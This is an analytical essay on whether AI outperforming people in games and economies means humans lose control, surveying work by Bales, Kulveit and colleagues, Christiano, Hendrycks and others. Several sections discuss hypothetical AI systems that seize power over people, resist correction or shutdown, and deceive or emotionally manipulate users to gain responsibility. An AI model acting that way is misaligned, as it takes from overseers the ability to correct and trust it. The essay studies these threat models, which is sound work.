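# Does AI Dominance in Games and Economies Mean Loss of Human Control?

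## What it means to be outcompeted and what it means to lose control

AI systems beat the best human players at chess, Go and poker, and companies are giving them a growing share of the work that people used to do for pay. Some writers on AI governance and the philosophy of technology infer that people will lose control over what happens to them. Others accept that machines will outperform people but deny that people will therefore lose control. They disagree partly over facts about future technology and partly because "being outcompeted" and "losing control" are vague. Both terms need to be defined before anyone can say whether being outcompeted leads to losing control.

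In business, people who are outperformed often stay in charge. In June 2025 Kering, the luxury group that the Pinault family controls, announced that Luca de Meo, then head of the carmaker Renault, would become its chief executive, while François-Henri Pinault stayed on as chair. *Nepotism or stewardship* (ECGI, 2026), which draws on more than 1,600 appointments at listed family firms, reports that a family which gives the top job to an outsider often keeps the chair and tends to keep its voting rights. With enough votes, the family can dismiss the outsider, however well the outsider performs. The outsider may well be the better manager. Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues studied 5,334 successions in Danish firms between 1994 and 2002. To separate the manager's effect from the state of the firm, they used the sex of the departing chief's first child, which influences whether a relative takes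 over but has no obvious bearing on profits. Family successors lowered the operating return on assets by at least four percentage points, against a sample average of 6.5 percent. The worldwide data are more favorable to families, and *Nepotism or stewardship* finds no automatic gain in profitability from hiring an outsider.

Founders of start-ups often lack that protection. In an interview with Voyles for the business school CKGSB, Noam Wasserman, who collects data on start-ups, said that 52% of the founder-CEOs in his data had lost the post by their third round of financing, and that nearly three-fourths of those had not left voluntarily. Investors had gained board seats by funding the companies, and the board decides who runs the company. Founders have a reason to accept these terms. In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, Wasserman (2016) found across 6,130 American start-ups that firms whose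 founders still controlled the board or held the top job were worth significantly less. An owner and an ousted founder may both be worse managers than their successors, but the owner can dismiss the successor, whereas the board could dismiss the founder.

### Dominance in a game, a market and an economy

A dominant player is the one whose decisions and performance most determine the results. In a game, the results are wins and losses under fixed rules, so a program that reliably beats every human opponent is dominant, but only within that game. In a market, a firm is dominant when its prices and output largely determine what customers pay and what rivals can sell.

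Unlike a game, an economy has no single score that shows who is ahead. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that people can lose influence step by step without any AI seizing power, uses two rough measures of people's role in the economy. About 60% of American national output goes to pay for labour, a share that has held for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. By these measures, people do most of the producing and most of the choosing. AI systems might one day do nearly all the work while people still decide what to buy, in which case AI would dominate supply and people would dominate demand. A claim that AI "dominates the economy" therefore needs to specify whether it means supply, demand or both.

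### Meaningful human control

A detailed account of control over machines came out of a debate among campaigners and diplomats about weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Many of them settled on the principle that, in the words of the campaign group Article 36, "humans not computers and their algorithms" should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so stay morally responsible for them. The principle did not specify what that control consisted of.

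Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to supply the missing theory. They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough for control, because that person may only press a button when a light comes on, without the information or options to do anything else. Real causal influence is not enough either, because a person who has it may still misjudge what the machine can do. They therefore turn to the philosophy of free will, specifically John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's view that people are responsible for an act when it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. They make each half of that view a necessary condition for control over a machine.

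The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software or hardware lie between a person and the final effect. If the reasons or the facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently to match. Good results alone do not establish tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that sorted its pictures of wolves and huskies correctly, but had learned to do so by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

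The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system is in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. The analogy is to a drunk driver, who is unfit to answer for anything at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of an earlier choice to drink. The condition fails when no single person understands both. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that duty but overestimate what the weapon can do.

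Neither condition requires the human to outperform the AI system. Airline pilots, for example, defer by default to collision-avoidance systems in split-second emergencies but can still override them. The person also doesn't need to be close to the action in time or place. A dominant AI system could therefore meet both conditions in principle, while a mediocre one could fail them.

The account is narrower than everyday talk of control in two respects. Meeting its two conditions, tracking and tracing, does not guarantee good outcomes, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both. The account also leaves open whose reasons the system should track, since those of an operator, a designer or a legislator may all qualify. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, observes that the term has spread from weapons to many other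 settings. The second question can be harder to answer in those settings. For a single car or drone, there are few candidates. But when millions of AI systems act for different owners, whose reasons the economy as a whole should follow is a political question that the two conditions cannot settle.

### Power to do things and power over people

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask when people control a given machine. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) asks what would happen to people if AI systems acquired a great deal of power. He distinguishes two kinds of power. *Power-to* is the capacity to do many things, which money or technology can provide. *Power-over* is the capacity to get others to do what they otherwise would not. Being under someone's power is not always a loss. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who sets the training and assigns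 positions with the team's consent and for its good.

He then distinguishes three ways in which people could be worse placed:

- *Domination* is illegitimate power-over. An AI system that used repressive measures to stop people from interfering with it would dominate them. On one philosophical view the mere ability to do so is enough, though Bales concentrates on power that a system actually exercises.
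- *Incapacitation* is the loss of people's capacity to build good daily lives. AI systems that took most of the land and natural resources could leave people without food or shelter and never give anyone an order.
- *Disenfranchisement* is the loss of humanity's influence over the course of civilisation. In Bales's example AI systems settle and run the rest of the galaxy, while people keep Earth and live well there.

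With these distinctions he examines a simple argument that lies behind much of the worry:

1. AI systems will gain power.
2. Whenever one party gains power, another loses it.
3. So people will lose power.

The argument looks valid because the word "power" appears in every line, but the first two premises depend on different senses of it. The reasons for believing the first premise concern power-to. Money, computing capacity and energy help with almost any goal, so a system with almost any goal has some reason to acquire them. The second premise is true of domination, because nobody can dominate without someone to dominate, but it is false of power-to. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth, and the patients gain years in which to do things, so both have more power-to than before.

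| Meaning of "power" | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-to throughout | Has support | False | The argument has a false premise |
| Illegitimate power-over throughout | Needs its own argument | True | The conclusion follows once someone establishes premise 1 |
| Power-to in premise 1, power-over in premise 2 | Has support | True | The conclusion does not follow |

Both premises are plausible on the evidence so far only in the last row, where the term they are supposed to share means something different in each. Bales calls this an equivocation. He also avoids calling power "zero-sum", which would mean that one side's gain exactly equals the other's loss, because gains and losses of power have no obvious common measure.

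An invalid argument can still have a true conclusion. Taking venture capital does not logically imply losing the chief executive's job, yet about half of the founders in Wasserman's data had lost it by the third round of funding. Similarly, AI power may not logically imply human disempowerment, but there could still be a fair chance of it happening. To show that there is, an argument has to describe how it would happen and give grounds for each step.

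### What would repair the argument

One way to repair the argument is to show that AI systems would acquire power over people as a means to their other goals. They could do this to get useful work out of people, or to prevent people from shutting them down or building a rival. Bales says this requires the systems' abilities to fall in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are strong enough to overpower people but still weak enough to need human labour or fear human interference. A system far more capable than that would have little reason to seek power over people.

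His other condition is that force must serve the system better than trade. He doubts that it generally would, because war uses up resources even for the winner, and people under attack would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled, perhaps in alliance with the attacker's competitors. An AI system that instead paid people for their work might leave them more able to live as they wished. Trade would not fully protect people, because a rich trading partner can use economic pressure to get its way, as critics say of both the Bretton Woods institutions and China's Belt and Road Initiative. But if the system would choose trade over force, Bales argues, the case for disempowerment also needs an explanation of how an economic relationship would disempower people.

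The argument can also be made using power-to alone. Acquiring scarce resources leaves less for others, and using them changes the world others have to live in, as clearing a forest does. This version doesn't require the systems to be in a Goldilocks zone, because people could suffer without being either useful or threatening to them.

Both routes depend heavily on whether AI systems have *broadly scoped* goals, meaning goals that cover long periods and large scales. Bales compares two stock-trading systems. One has to advise, within the next minute, on whether to make a particular trade, so it has little use for a continent's resources. The other has to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, so it can always use more resources and may treat even slight human interference as an obstacle. Bales thinks it is an open empirical question whether AI systems will have broadly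 scoped goals.

Hawaii in the 1880s offers a human example of power-to turning into power-over. Greenspan reports for History.com that sugar planters had come to control about four-fifths of the farmable land. They dominated the islands' economy but were dissatisfied with their political position. In 1887 they forced King Kalākaua, at gunpoint, to sign a new constitution that, according to National Geographic's *How white planters usurped last Hawaiian queen*, took the vote from three out of four Native Hawaiians. Land gave the planters the means and a motive, but Native Hawaiians lost the vote only after the planters took the further step of using force. The planters had large ambitions and found force effective, and Bales says one cannot take either feature for granted in AI.

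He closes with ten claims on which the case for radical disempowerment leans:

1. Some AI systems will be goal-driven.
2. Some of those will have broadly scoped goals.
3. People will lack the control over these goals that they would need to make them conducive to human flourishing.
4. The goals will give the systems an incentive to seek power.
5. Some goal-driven systems will be substantially more capable than people at a range of relevant tasks.
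6. Goal-driven systems will outnumber people.
7. People will voluntarily hand them substantial power.
8. The Goldilocks zone exists.
9. Force will secure human labour and remove human threats more effectively than peaceful cooperation.
10. AI systems will seek power-to in settings where acquiring it disempowers others.

The worst could happen without all ten being true, and all ten together would not make it certain. Bales thinks the case is relatively strong if one grants the assumptions of writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expect vastly superior systems in unbounded pursuit of power, but he finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, is more willing to defend such premises: that it is practically possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100, that competition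 will lead people to build it, that getting its goals right is a hard technical problem, and that a system with the wrong goals will try to disempower people. Dung's argument does not depend on using "power" in two senses, because the attempt to disempower people is itself one of the premises, so a critic has to dispute the premises.

Both philosophers are concerned with AI systems that seize power. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of control that doesn't require any system to intend to seize power, so their argument would be unaffected even if most of Bales's claims about goals were false. Bales notes that many systems with modest goals might together do what one ambitious system would, but leaves that possibility for other work.

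### Control, welfare and which people

Much of the debate conflates three questions: whether people keep control, whether they stay safe and well off, and which people are meant. An answer to one settles little about the others. The people on Bales's AI-surrounded Earth are prosperous but have no say in most of what civilisation does. The commander who orders an unlawful attack has control, but the victims are not safe. Disenfranchisement in Bales's sense is a loss by humanity as a whole, so a world in which one dictator directed every AI system would not count, even though nearly everybody in it would have lost control. Power would have become concentrated in human hands rather than passed to AI, and the two outcomes call for different remedies.

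Kulveit and colleagues use *relative disempowerment* to describe a situation in which people remain well off, and may grow richer, while their share of influence shrinks. Labour's share of national income gradually falls towards zero, and people live on returns from capital, government redistribution or a basic income. Economic growth is strong, which makes the change easy to miss. As a cultural parallel, they cite many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures are marginal in the states around them.

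In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is nominally rich. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Suppliers might stop maintaining the infrastructure people depend on once humans account for too little of the spending. Markets might become too fast and complex for people to take part in or regulate.

Absolute disempowerment is a form of Bales's incapacitation, and nobody disputes that it would be a disaster. Relative disempowerment is harder to judge. The citizens of a small country control a tiny share of the world economy and can still govern themselves, so a shrinking share is not in itself a loss of control. It becomes one when the larger party starts deciding matters that the smaller party used to decide for itself, and in the extreme it becomes disenfranchisement. Kulveit and colleagues count relative disempowerment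 as an enormous loss even if people remain comfortable, because people could no longer direct resources to goals they chose.

Writers give four main answers to the question of whether being outcompeted means losing control. The first is that it does, because people will probably give most decisions to whatever makes them best, as AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024) argues. The second is that people stay in control if their AI agents are loyal to them, much as owning far superior software does not generally seem to disempower anyone now. The third is that law can protect people who no longer lead by securing their property and rights against more capable parties. The fourth disputes that people will be fully outcompeted, holding that AI will not dominate every part of the economy and that people will therefore keep work, income and bargaining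 power of their own.

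## The case that being outcompeted leads to loss of control

The shortest statement of the case is on the wiki of AI Impacts, a group that researches the risks of AI. Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart call it "loss of control through inferiority" and begin with driving. Human control of a car may soon be a disadvantage and therefore rare, and AI Impacts suggests that the same could happen wherever people now use judgment. The argument has five steps:

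1. AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions.
2. People will therefore probably give most decisions to AI systems, wherever competence matters.
3. AI systems will often be able to take further decisions that nobody meant to give them, because better judgment lets them manipulate situations.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, people will lose control of the future.
5. If people do not control the future, it will be bad by human values.

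"Better" in step 1 can mean that a system reasons better, costs less or works faster, and the later steps depend on which is meant. Step 2 does not require superhuman intelligence, because a firm has a reason to replace a purchasing manager with a system that reasons no better but costs far less. Step 3 does require something close to it, since a cheap, mediocre system has no special ability to manipulate anyone.

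The argument depends mostly on step 4. The first two steps are forecasts about technology and how employers will use it, and many people who reject the conclusion accept both. Step 4 goes from who makes the decisions to who has control, but whoever makes the decisions may not have control. A controlling family, for example, can hire an outside chief executive and still be able to dismiss them. The one counterargument that AI Impacts records is also an objection to this step. It says that owning far superior software does not generally seem to disempower people. Step 4 holds only if something prevents people from directing, correcting or dismissing the systems that decide for them.

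Two of the people whom AI Impacts quotes as probable supporters of this argument describe humans losing control through deception. Ajeya Cotra compares humanity to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and has no adult allies. The child has to hire someone to run it, but can't use interviews, work trials or references to tell an honest applicant from one who merely knows how to appear honest. Richard Ngo describes AI assistants that manipulate their users emotionally, give them biased information, and gain more and more responsibility until they effectively control large corporations. Both accounts involve AI systems whose goals differ from those of their users, and both would be much less convincing if developers could reliably check a system's goals before deploying it.

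### Too many machine workers to manage

The AI researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion with an argument that doesn't depend on AI deception. In *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014), he predicted that AI would speed up economic growth at least tenfold and that human wages would fall, probably very far. He thought both were relatively likely and, on balance, good for people. He also predicted that human values would no longer be the only thing shaping the future, which he called more speculative and more important in the long run.

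Christiano observes that most of the processes that change the world, such as asteroid strikes and continental drift, have no goal. People do, and their actions matter more as their abilities grow, so he expects that if people survive, the world will end up roughly as they want it. He sees organisations as the first faint sign of something that could compete with people to shape the world. He imagines PepsiCo controlling 30% of all resources and using them for a corporate mission that interests no human being. That would be surprising today, because PepsiCo consists of people who are legally bound to act in other people's interest. But a company under automated management could pursue profit with nobody inside it who had any other goal.

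People might try to keep managing such companies with the help of machine assistants. Christiano thinks this becomes implausible as the economy grows. He asks the reader to imagine a minority of 7 billion people managing the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers (1,000 for every living person), and then 70 trillion (10,000 for every living person). These ratios alone do not prove his point, because the head of a large company already directs a hundred thousand employees through layers of managers. His stronger claim is that the AI systems people leave alone will outnumber and outperform those they manage closely. If close management slows a firm down and slow firms lose business, the market will shift towards the least supervised systems, even if every owner would prefer to supervise. Most of this pressure would disappear if supervision were reliable and took little time or money.

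Christiano also expected little resistance, because he thought that most people do not much care whether the agents that hold resources share their long-term values, and that machines would be able to argue persuasively that they deserve moral standing. Yet of his three impacts, he judged this one the easiest to prevent through coordination, whether by regulation or among researchers, because people would have to give up much less than if they went without growth or machine labour. He therefore treated step 4 as something that may happen if nobody organises to prevent it.

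### How institutions come to need people less

Christiano remarked that PepsiCo is made of people, and Kulveit and colleagues extend the point to the economy, culture and the state. They argue that all three serve people for two reasons. The first is that people steer them explicitly, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The second is that they cannot run without human workers, soldiers, taxpayers and audiences, so they have to keep those people alive, reasonably capable and fairly cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues consider this dependence more important than explicit steering, and think that people underrate it because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

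Replacing people with AI directly removes the implicit support. It also weakens the explicit support, because a strike has no effect on an employer who does not need the strikers, and a boycott has little effect on a firm that sells mostly to other automated firms.

In the economy, their example is a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas serve the coffee drinker because the drinker has money, and most drinkers have money because they do useful work themselves. If AI does the work, the money by default goes elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues name four incentives for firms to make the change:

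- Firms that insist on strict human oversight lose to firms that do not.
- A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train.
- Human labour comes with minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, and AI labour has few equivalents.
- People stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, and firms stop paying for the training.

The last incentive can make a forecast of automation partly self-fulfilling. If too few people learn a trade because they expect AI to take it over, employers will need AI sooner than they otherwise would.

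Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, practices and works of art as cultural variants that compete to spread. Until now all of them have needed human hosts, which limited the harm they could do, because an ideology that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read could spread an idea whether or not it was good for any human community. As an early case, Kulveit and colleagues cite a hostile and emotionally volatile persona that called itself Sydney and emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company. The case is modest evidence because people did much of the spreading, the harm was small,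 and AI companies now usually adjust their public models to keep the persona from appearing.

The state depends on people for taxes, security and the working of the law. A government that relies on taxing its citizens has a reason to educate them and keep them productive, and Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live on oil revenue as a sign of what happens when that reason weakens. A government whose soldiers and police come from the population also cannot treat people too badly, because those forces may refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Automated forces would have no such ties to the population, and they might also detect and break up unrest before it put any pressure on the government. In the courts and ministries, human officials apply rules with some discretion. If AI systems drafted and interpreted most of the law, the law could become too complex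 for citizens to use without AI.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these systems will correct each other, with governments regulating markets and public opinion restraining governments. Power in one system can be used to influence the others for any purpose. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its money to shape both public policy and attitudes to smoking. The same incentives to adopt AI also operate in all three systems at once.

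Their other reason concerns the standard remedy for mass unemployment, which is to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. This would solve the economic problem, but people would depend on the state for their living when it no longer depended on them for revenue. The government would then have economic leverage over citizens who had lost their own. Redistribution could still be the right policy, but it would need political protections that didn't rely on the government needing citizens' taxes.

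### From an automated manager to a law nobody can contest

A hypothetical freight company shows how these losses could connect. A rival lets AI systems choose routes, suppliers and staff, and quotes lower prices. The company keeps human managers to approve each decision, loses contracts, and drops the approvals after a few years. Other firms do the same. Students stop training in logistics, and eventually no firm could return to human management even if its owners wanted to.

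The managers and clerks who lost their jobs used to pay income tax, and they could stop the movement of goods by striking. The government now makes up the missing revenue by taxing the freight companies' profits, and spends part of it on supporting the households that lost their wages. Ministers have more reason to please the companies than the former employees, who can no longer strike. The companies successfully lobby for rules that suit automated operators.

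A transport regulator receives more filings than its staff can read, so it buys an AI system to review them. Later it uses another to draft its rules, which grow longer and change every week. A haulier who loses her licence under one of these rules needs an AI system to find out what she did wrong and to write her appeal. The official who hears the appeal uses yet another to interpret the rule. The haulier still has a vote and a formal right to be heard, but nobody involved can explain the decision or tell her what argument would change it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition fails here because no person can both understand what the system does and answer for it.

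Every AI system in the story does what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues stress that society can drift away from human interests even while each system follows its instructions correctly.

The whole story is less likely than any one of its six steps: firms automate management, human skills wither, the tax base shifts, companies gain political weight that workers lose, regulators automate their rules, and appeals become empty. If each step had an 80% chance of holding independently of the others, all six would hold only about 26% of the time (0.8^6). Kulveit and colleagues could reply that the steps are not independent, since on their account a loss in one place makes losses elsewhere more likely, and that many other sequences could lead to the same result. Both replies raise the probability, though by an unknown amount. Kulveit and colleagues also quote Andrew Critch's forecast of a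 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that ends in extinction, but that is a personal estimate.

The case is still an argument about incentives, not a measured trend. The International Conference on Machine Learning published it in July 2025 as *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, which is a format for defending a view. The longer version proposes measurements that could show whether the links are forming: AI's share of national output, counted separately from labour and capital; the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make; and the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it.

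### Why each delegation makes the next harder to refuse

Someone might accept the first half of the freight story but say that people could stop there and take the decisions back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, explains why stopping could get harder with every step.

In this argument, dependence on AI reinforces itself. AI systems begin with emails and administrative tasks, then run complex projects, then supervise whole departments and supply chains. Once automated operations set the pace of business, a firm needs more AI just to keep up with its competitors. People who try to oversee these operations mostly find that commerce now moves too fast for them to follow. They give up authority without intending to, because each decision saves time or money and makes sense given the earlier ones.

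After a while, giving up AI becomes too disruptive, because people lose the skills they would need to take back control and essential infrastructure comes to rely on automated processes. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the power grid, which no country could switch off without immense disruption. Similarly, an armed force that gave up AI would be outmatched by one that kept it, so governments would keep automated defences even if they disliked them.

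Refusing the next delegation therefore means losing business or security to rivals and having to rebuild abilities that people have let go. Earlier delegations increase both the loss and the rebuilding required. The first firm to automate its purchasing could reverse the decision within a month by rehiring the people it had just dismissed. Twenty years later, those people would have retired without being replaced, and the firm's suppliers would accept orders only from automated systems. Critch and Stuart Russell, in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, describe how suppliers could come to trade this way. Fully automated companies close deals faster with each other, so they prefer to trade with each other and form a "production web" that has no commercial reason to protect human well-being.

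The power grid is a less helpful comparison than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, because people cannot do without the grid but still control it. Regulators set its prices and safety rules, and its owners can dismiss its managers. Since dependence alone does not mean loss of control, the argument also needs its other two claims, that AI-run operations will become too fast and complex for people to understand and that people will lose the skills to intervene. Those claims are less well supported than the claim about dependence, and better tools for explaining what AI systems are doing could weaken both.

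Hendrycks and colleagues do not regard the outcome as fixed. They want governments to work on several hard problems, including how to keep meaningful human control over military command as armies bring AI into it. They also distinguish this structural loss of control from two other kinds, in which a person deliberately releases a dangerous system or automated AI research accidentally outruns its safeguards. Only the structural kind follows from being outcompeted. The other two could occur even if people still did nearly all the work.

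### Domination by a friendly system

So far, control has disappeared because people could no longer follow or reverse what AI systems did. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that people could lose their freedom to a very powerful AI system even if it never did anything against their interests. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets Sparrow's argument out in premises before criticising it:

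1. People should want to be free.
2. Anyone who should want freedom should also want to live under no dominating power.
3. A superintelligent AI would be such a power even if it were friendly, so people who want to avoid domination should not want one.
4. People should therefore hope that nobody creates a superintelligent AI, friendly or not.

The argument relies on a theory of freedom that Philip Pettit developed from the republican tradition in political thought. On this theory, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when the person subject to it has no reliable way to control it, however kind or wise it may be. Pettit's example is a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes. The horse is not free, because the rider could pull the reins at any time. Bales set this idea aside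 when he concentrated on power that AI systems actually exercise, but Sparrow holds that the capacity to interfere is enough for domination, even if it is never used.

Most of the dispute concerns premise 3, and Sparrow anticipates several objections to it. A friendly system might interfere only for people's own good, but Sparrow replies that it would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one. It might ask people what they wanted and then do it, as a good government does. Sparrow replies that citizens are free under a government only because they could overthrow it as a last resort, and he doubts that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence. Designers might make the system incapable of wanting to harm people. Sparrow doubts that they could do this, and also doubts that a system with its desires fixed in that way would still count as an agent. Finally, he applies Pettit's "eyeball test",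 according to which free citizens can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. He argues that people could not do this with something so much more powerful than themselves.

Luck tests the argument by replacing the AI with God. An all-powerful and perfectly good God could also interfere in anyone's choices, could not be overthrown, and would fail the eyeball test. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's reasoning should therefore hope that God does not exist, which Luck expects many people to find hard to accept. He suggests rejecting the full-strength version of premise 1. In his thought experiment, humanity becomes decadent and decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its comfort. In one version, the friendly AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI stops the attack. Luck thinks the second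 future is plainly better, although the AI in it dominates people. He concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much freedom as possible under a dominator that interferes only when that is right. He adds that parents have this kind of power over their children. He is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of dominator.

Luck agrees that a superintelligent AI would dominate people, and disputes only that this must be bad. His reply therefore challenges step 5 of the AI Impacts argument but not step 4. Both philosophers agree that people would not keep control of such an AI.

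Sparrow's argument applies only to a system that could overrule people and that they could not remove. An AI system that outperforms every accountant does not dominate anyone in Pettit's sense if its owner can switch it off. Being outcompeted in a market becomes domination only when the winner can also resist correction. Sparrow assumes that a superintelligence could do this, an assumption he takes from writers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky. His argument does not apply to systems that are superior at most work but remain subject to the courts and a working off switch.

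### What each version assumes about alignment

These arguments rest on very different assumptions about alignment, meaning whether AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Those assumptions determine which arguments would still hold if engineers solved alignment completely.

| Version | Assumption about the systems' goals | Effect of perfect alignment with each user |
|---|---|---|
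| AI Impacts | Step 3 requires systems that take decisions nobody gave them; the other steps leave the systems' goals open | Removes step 3; people would still hand over most decisions |
| Christiano | Unsupervised systems pursue goals that are easy to specify and useful, such as profit, but that people do not value for their own sake | Helps only where owners ask for more than profit |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Each system may do exactly what its owner asks | Little protection, and possibly faster replacement |
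| Hendrycks and colleagues, on structural loss of control | No system needs to seize power | Dependence still grows |
| Sparrow, as Luck reports him | The system may be entirely benevolent | None, if people still cannot overrule it |

Perfect alignment might speed up the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because firms and governments hand work more readily to systems they can trust. It would also make harmful businesses more effective. A company that profits from addiction would get a system that followed its instructions and was very good at finding addicts. One of Kulveit and colleagues' six core claims is that where society already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more efficiently.

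For this reason they use "alignment" more broadly than most engineers do, to mean how well an institution or a machine satisfies what people want. In this sense, an economy could be badly aligned even if every AI system in it were perfectly obedient. The broader usage lets us ask what the economy as a whole serves, though that is harder to test than whether a particular program follows its instructions. Cotra and Ngo, by contrast, describe a problem that a technical solution would largely remove. Evidence that AI companies were making progress on technical alignment would therefore count heavily against the versions of the argument that rely on deception, but only slightly against those about institutions.

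### The missing resistance

All the accounts of gradual loss give people a rather passive role. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, calls this their main weakness. He examines the account by Kulveit and colleagues and a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. In his view, both include only positive feedback, which reinforces a change, and omit the negative feedback that would slow or reverse it. Society therefore slides towards catastrophe in both without meaningful opposition, which he finds hard to reconcile with history.

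Jedlička describes several ways people could push back. What people believe about a technology can change what happens. If customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Warnings about AI could have the opposite effect, by prompting people to prevent the predicted disaster. People also organise against new technology. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, screenwriters in the United States went on strike for rules on the use of AI, and other opponents have tried hunger strikes and poisoning training data. Jedlička notes that the workers AI threatens are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier victims of automation.

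He also thinks a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely because countries have such different institutions. The European Union has a tradition of labour protection and market regulation, the Communist Party keeps tight control over the Chinese economy, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. Some people become attached to AI companions and may defend them politically, while others react against a system that seems to limit their freedom. He imagines conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on the technology, and movements of people who have lost out because of it.

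From this he derives the idea of a *social singularity*. Writers on AI use "technological singularity" for a point at which machine intelligence grows beyond human control or prediction. Jedlička's term refers to a break in society caused by people expecting such a point, when their responses become strong enough to redirect the development or use of AI. It could come before the technological singularity and might prevent it.

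The criticism is right that Kulveit and colleagues write only a few sentences about revolt, but they do consider whether people will resist. They ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and they answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence both policy and public opinion. They also expect automated policing to make protest less effective. On divergence between countries, they argue that a country that gave up the economic benefits of AI to protect its citizens' influence might fall behind, leaving the most powerful economies in the states where people had the least say. Divergence would then only delay the outcome, unless countries coordinated.

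Some of Jedlička's own examples support the arguments he criticizes. He acknowledges that the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived and that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades. He also concedes that a society could follow the gradual path for a long time before any revolt, and that some futures may end in the disempowerment he thinks less likely. His paper gives reasons to expect more possible futures but doesn't estimate how many of them leave people in control. A conflict over AI could also end with one group of people controlling the machines and excluding everyone else, which would concentrate power without preserving control for humans in general.

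Kulveit and colleagues say that intervention is currently possible, and they recommend mandatory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and faster democratic procedures, among other measures. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more a rule reduces profit, the stronger the incentive to evade it. Successful resistance would not refute their claim about what incentives produce by default, but it would count against their stronger statement that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process.

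The remaining disagreement is largely about timing. The screenwriters could pressure the studios because the studios still needed their scripts. Most of the historical resistance that Jedlička cites was strong for the same reason, since people could withhold work and governments had to rely on other people to suppress them. Kulveit and colleagues predict that replacing people with AI will remove this leverage. If a social singularity comes early, as Jedlička thinks it could, people will still have their labour, taxes and military service to bargain with. But if they organise only after employers and governments can do without them, they will have to rely on votes and legal rights that officials no longer have a practical need to respect.

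## The case that people with loyal AI agents stay in control

AI Impacts records an objection to its own argument: owning far superior software does not generally disempower people. The objection extends to software that makes many decisions while carrying out its owner's wishes. A route planner, for example, chooses turns better than most drivers could, but the driver still chooses the destination. A route planner does only one thing, though, and a driver who distrusts it can turn the other way. An owner whose AI system ran a whole company might be unable to tell whether it was still doing what the owner wanted. The objection therefore applies to powerful AI only if such systems are aligned.

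The AI researcher Tom Davidson defends this position in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He calls these notes very rough and wrote them after spending a couple of days on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He accepts that people will stop earning wages and that AI systems will do almost all the work and make almost all the decisions, but he argues that people as a whole lose control only if the systems are misaligned. If the systems are loyal, the likely bad outcome is that a few people gain power over everyone else.

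### Where the income goes

Kulveit and colleagues infer that human influence will shrink once people stop earning wages. Davidson replies that income would then go by default to the owners of capital, who are people. AI systems might earn wages themselves, but companies can quickly add computing power and run more copies, so competition could push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, leaving them nothing to save. If they earned more, governments could tax most of the surplus and give the money to people.

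Nor does he see why competition would lead AI systems to own capital. An owner can let an AI system make as much money as possible, with no supervision at all, and still own the proceeds. This partly answers Christiano's worry that the least supervised businesses will win, because an unsupervised business can still have a human owner. (Whether that owner's share would keep its value is a further question.)

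A commenter on the post objected that the point about wages would also imply that no company could ever grow, since competition would push its revenue down to its costs. The commenter noted that some companies do earn a surplus, reinvest it and gain a lasting advantage. Davidson conceded that AI wages would probably not fall all the way to running costs, but expected them to come close.

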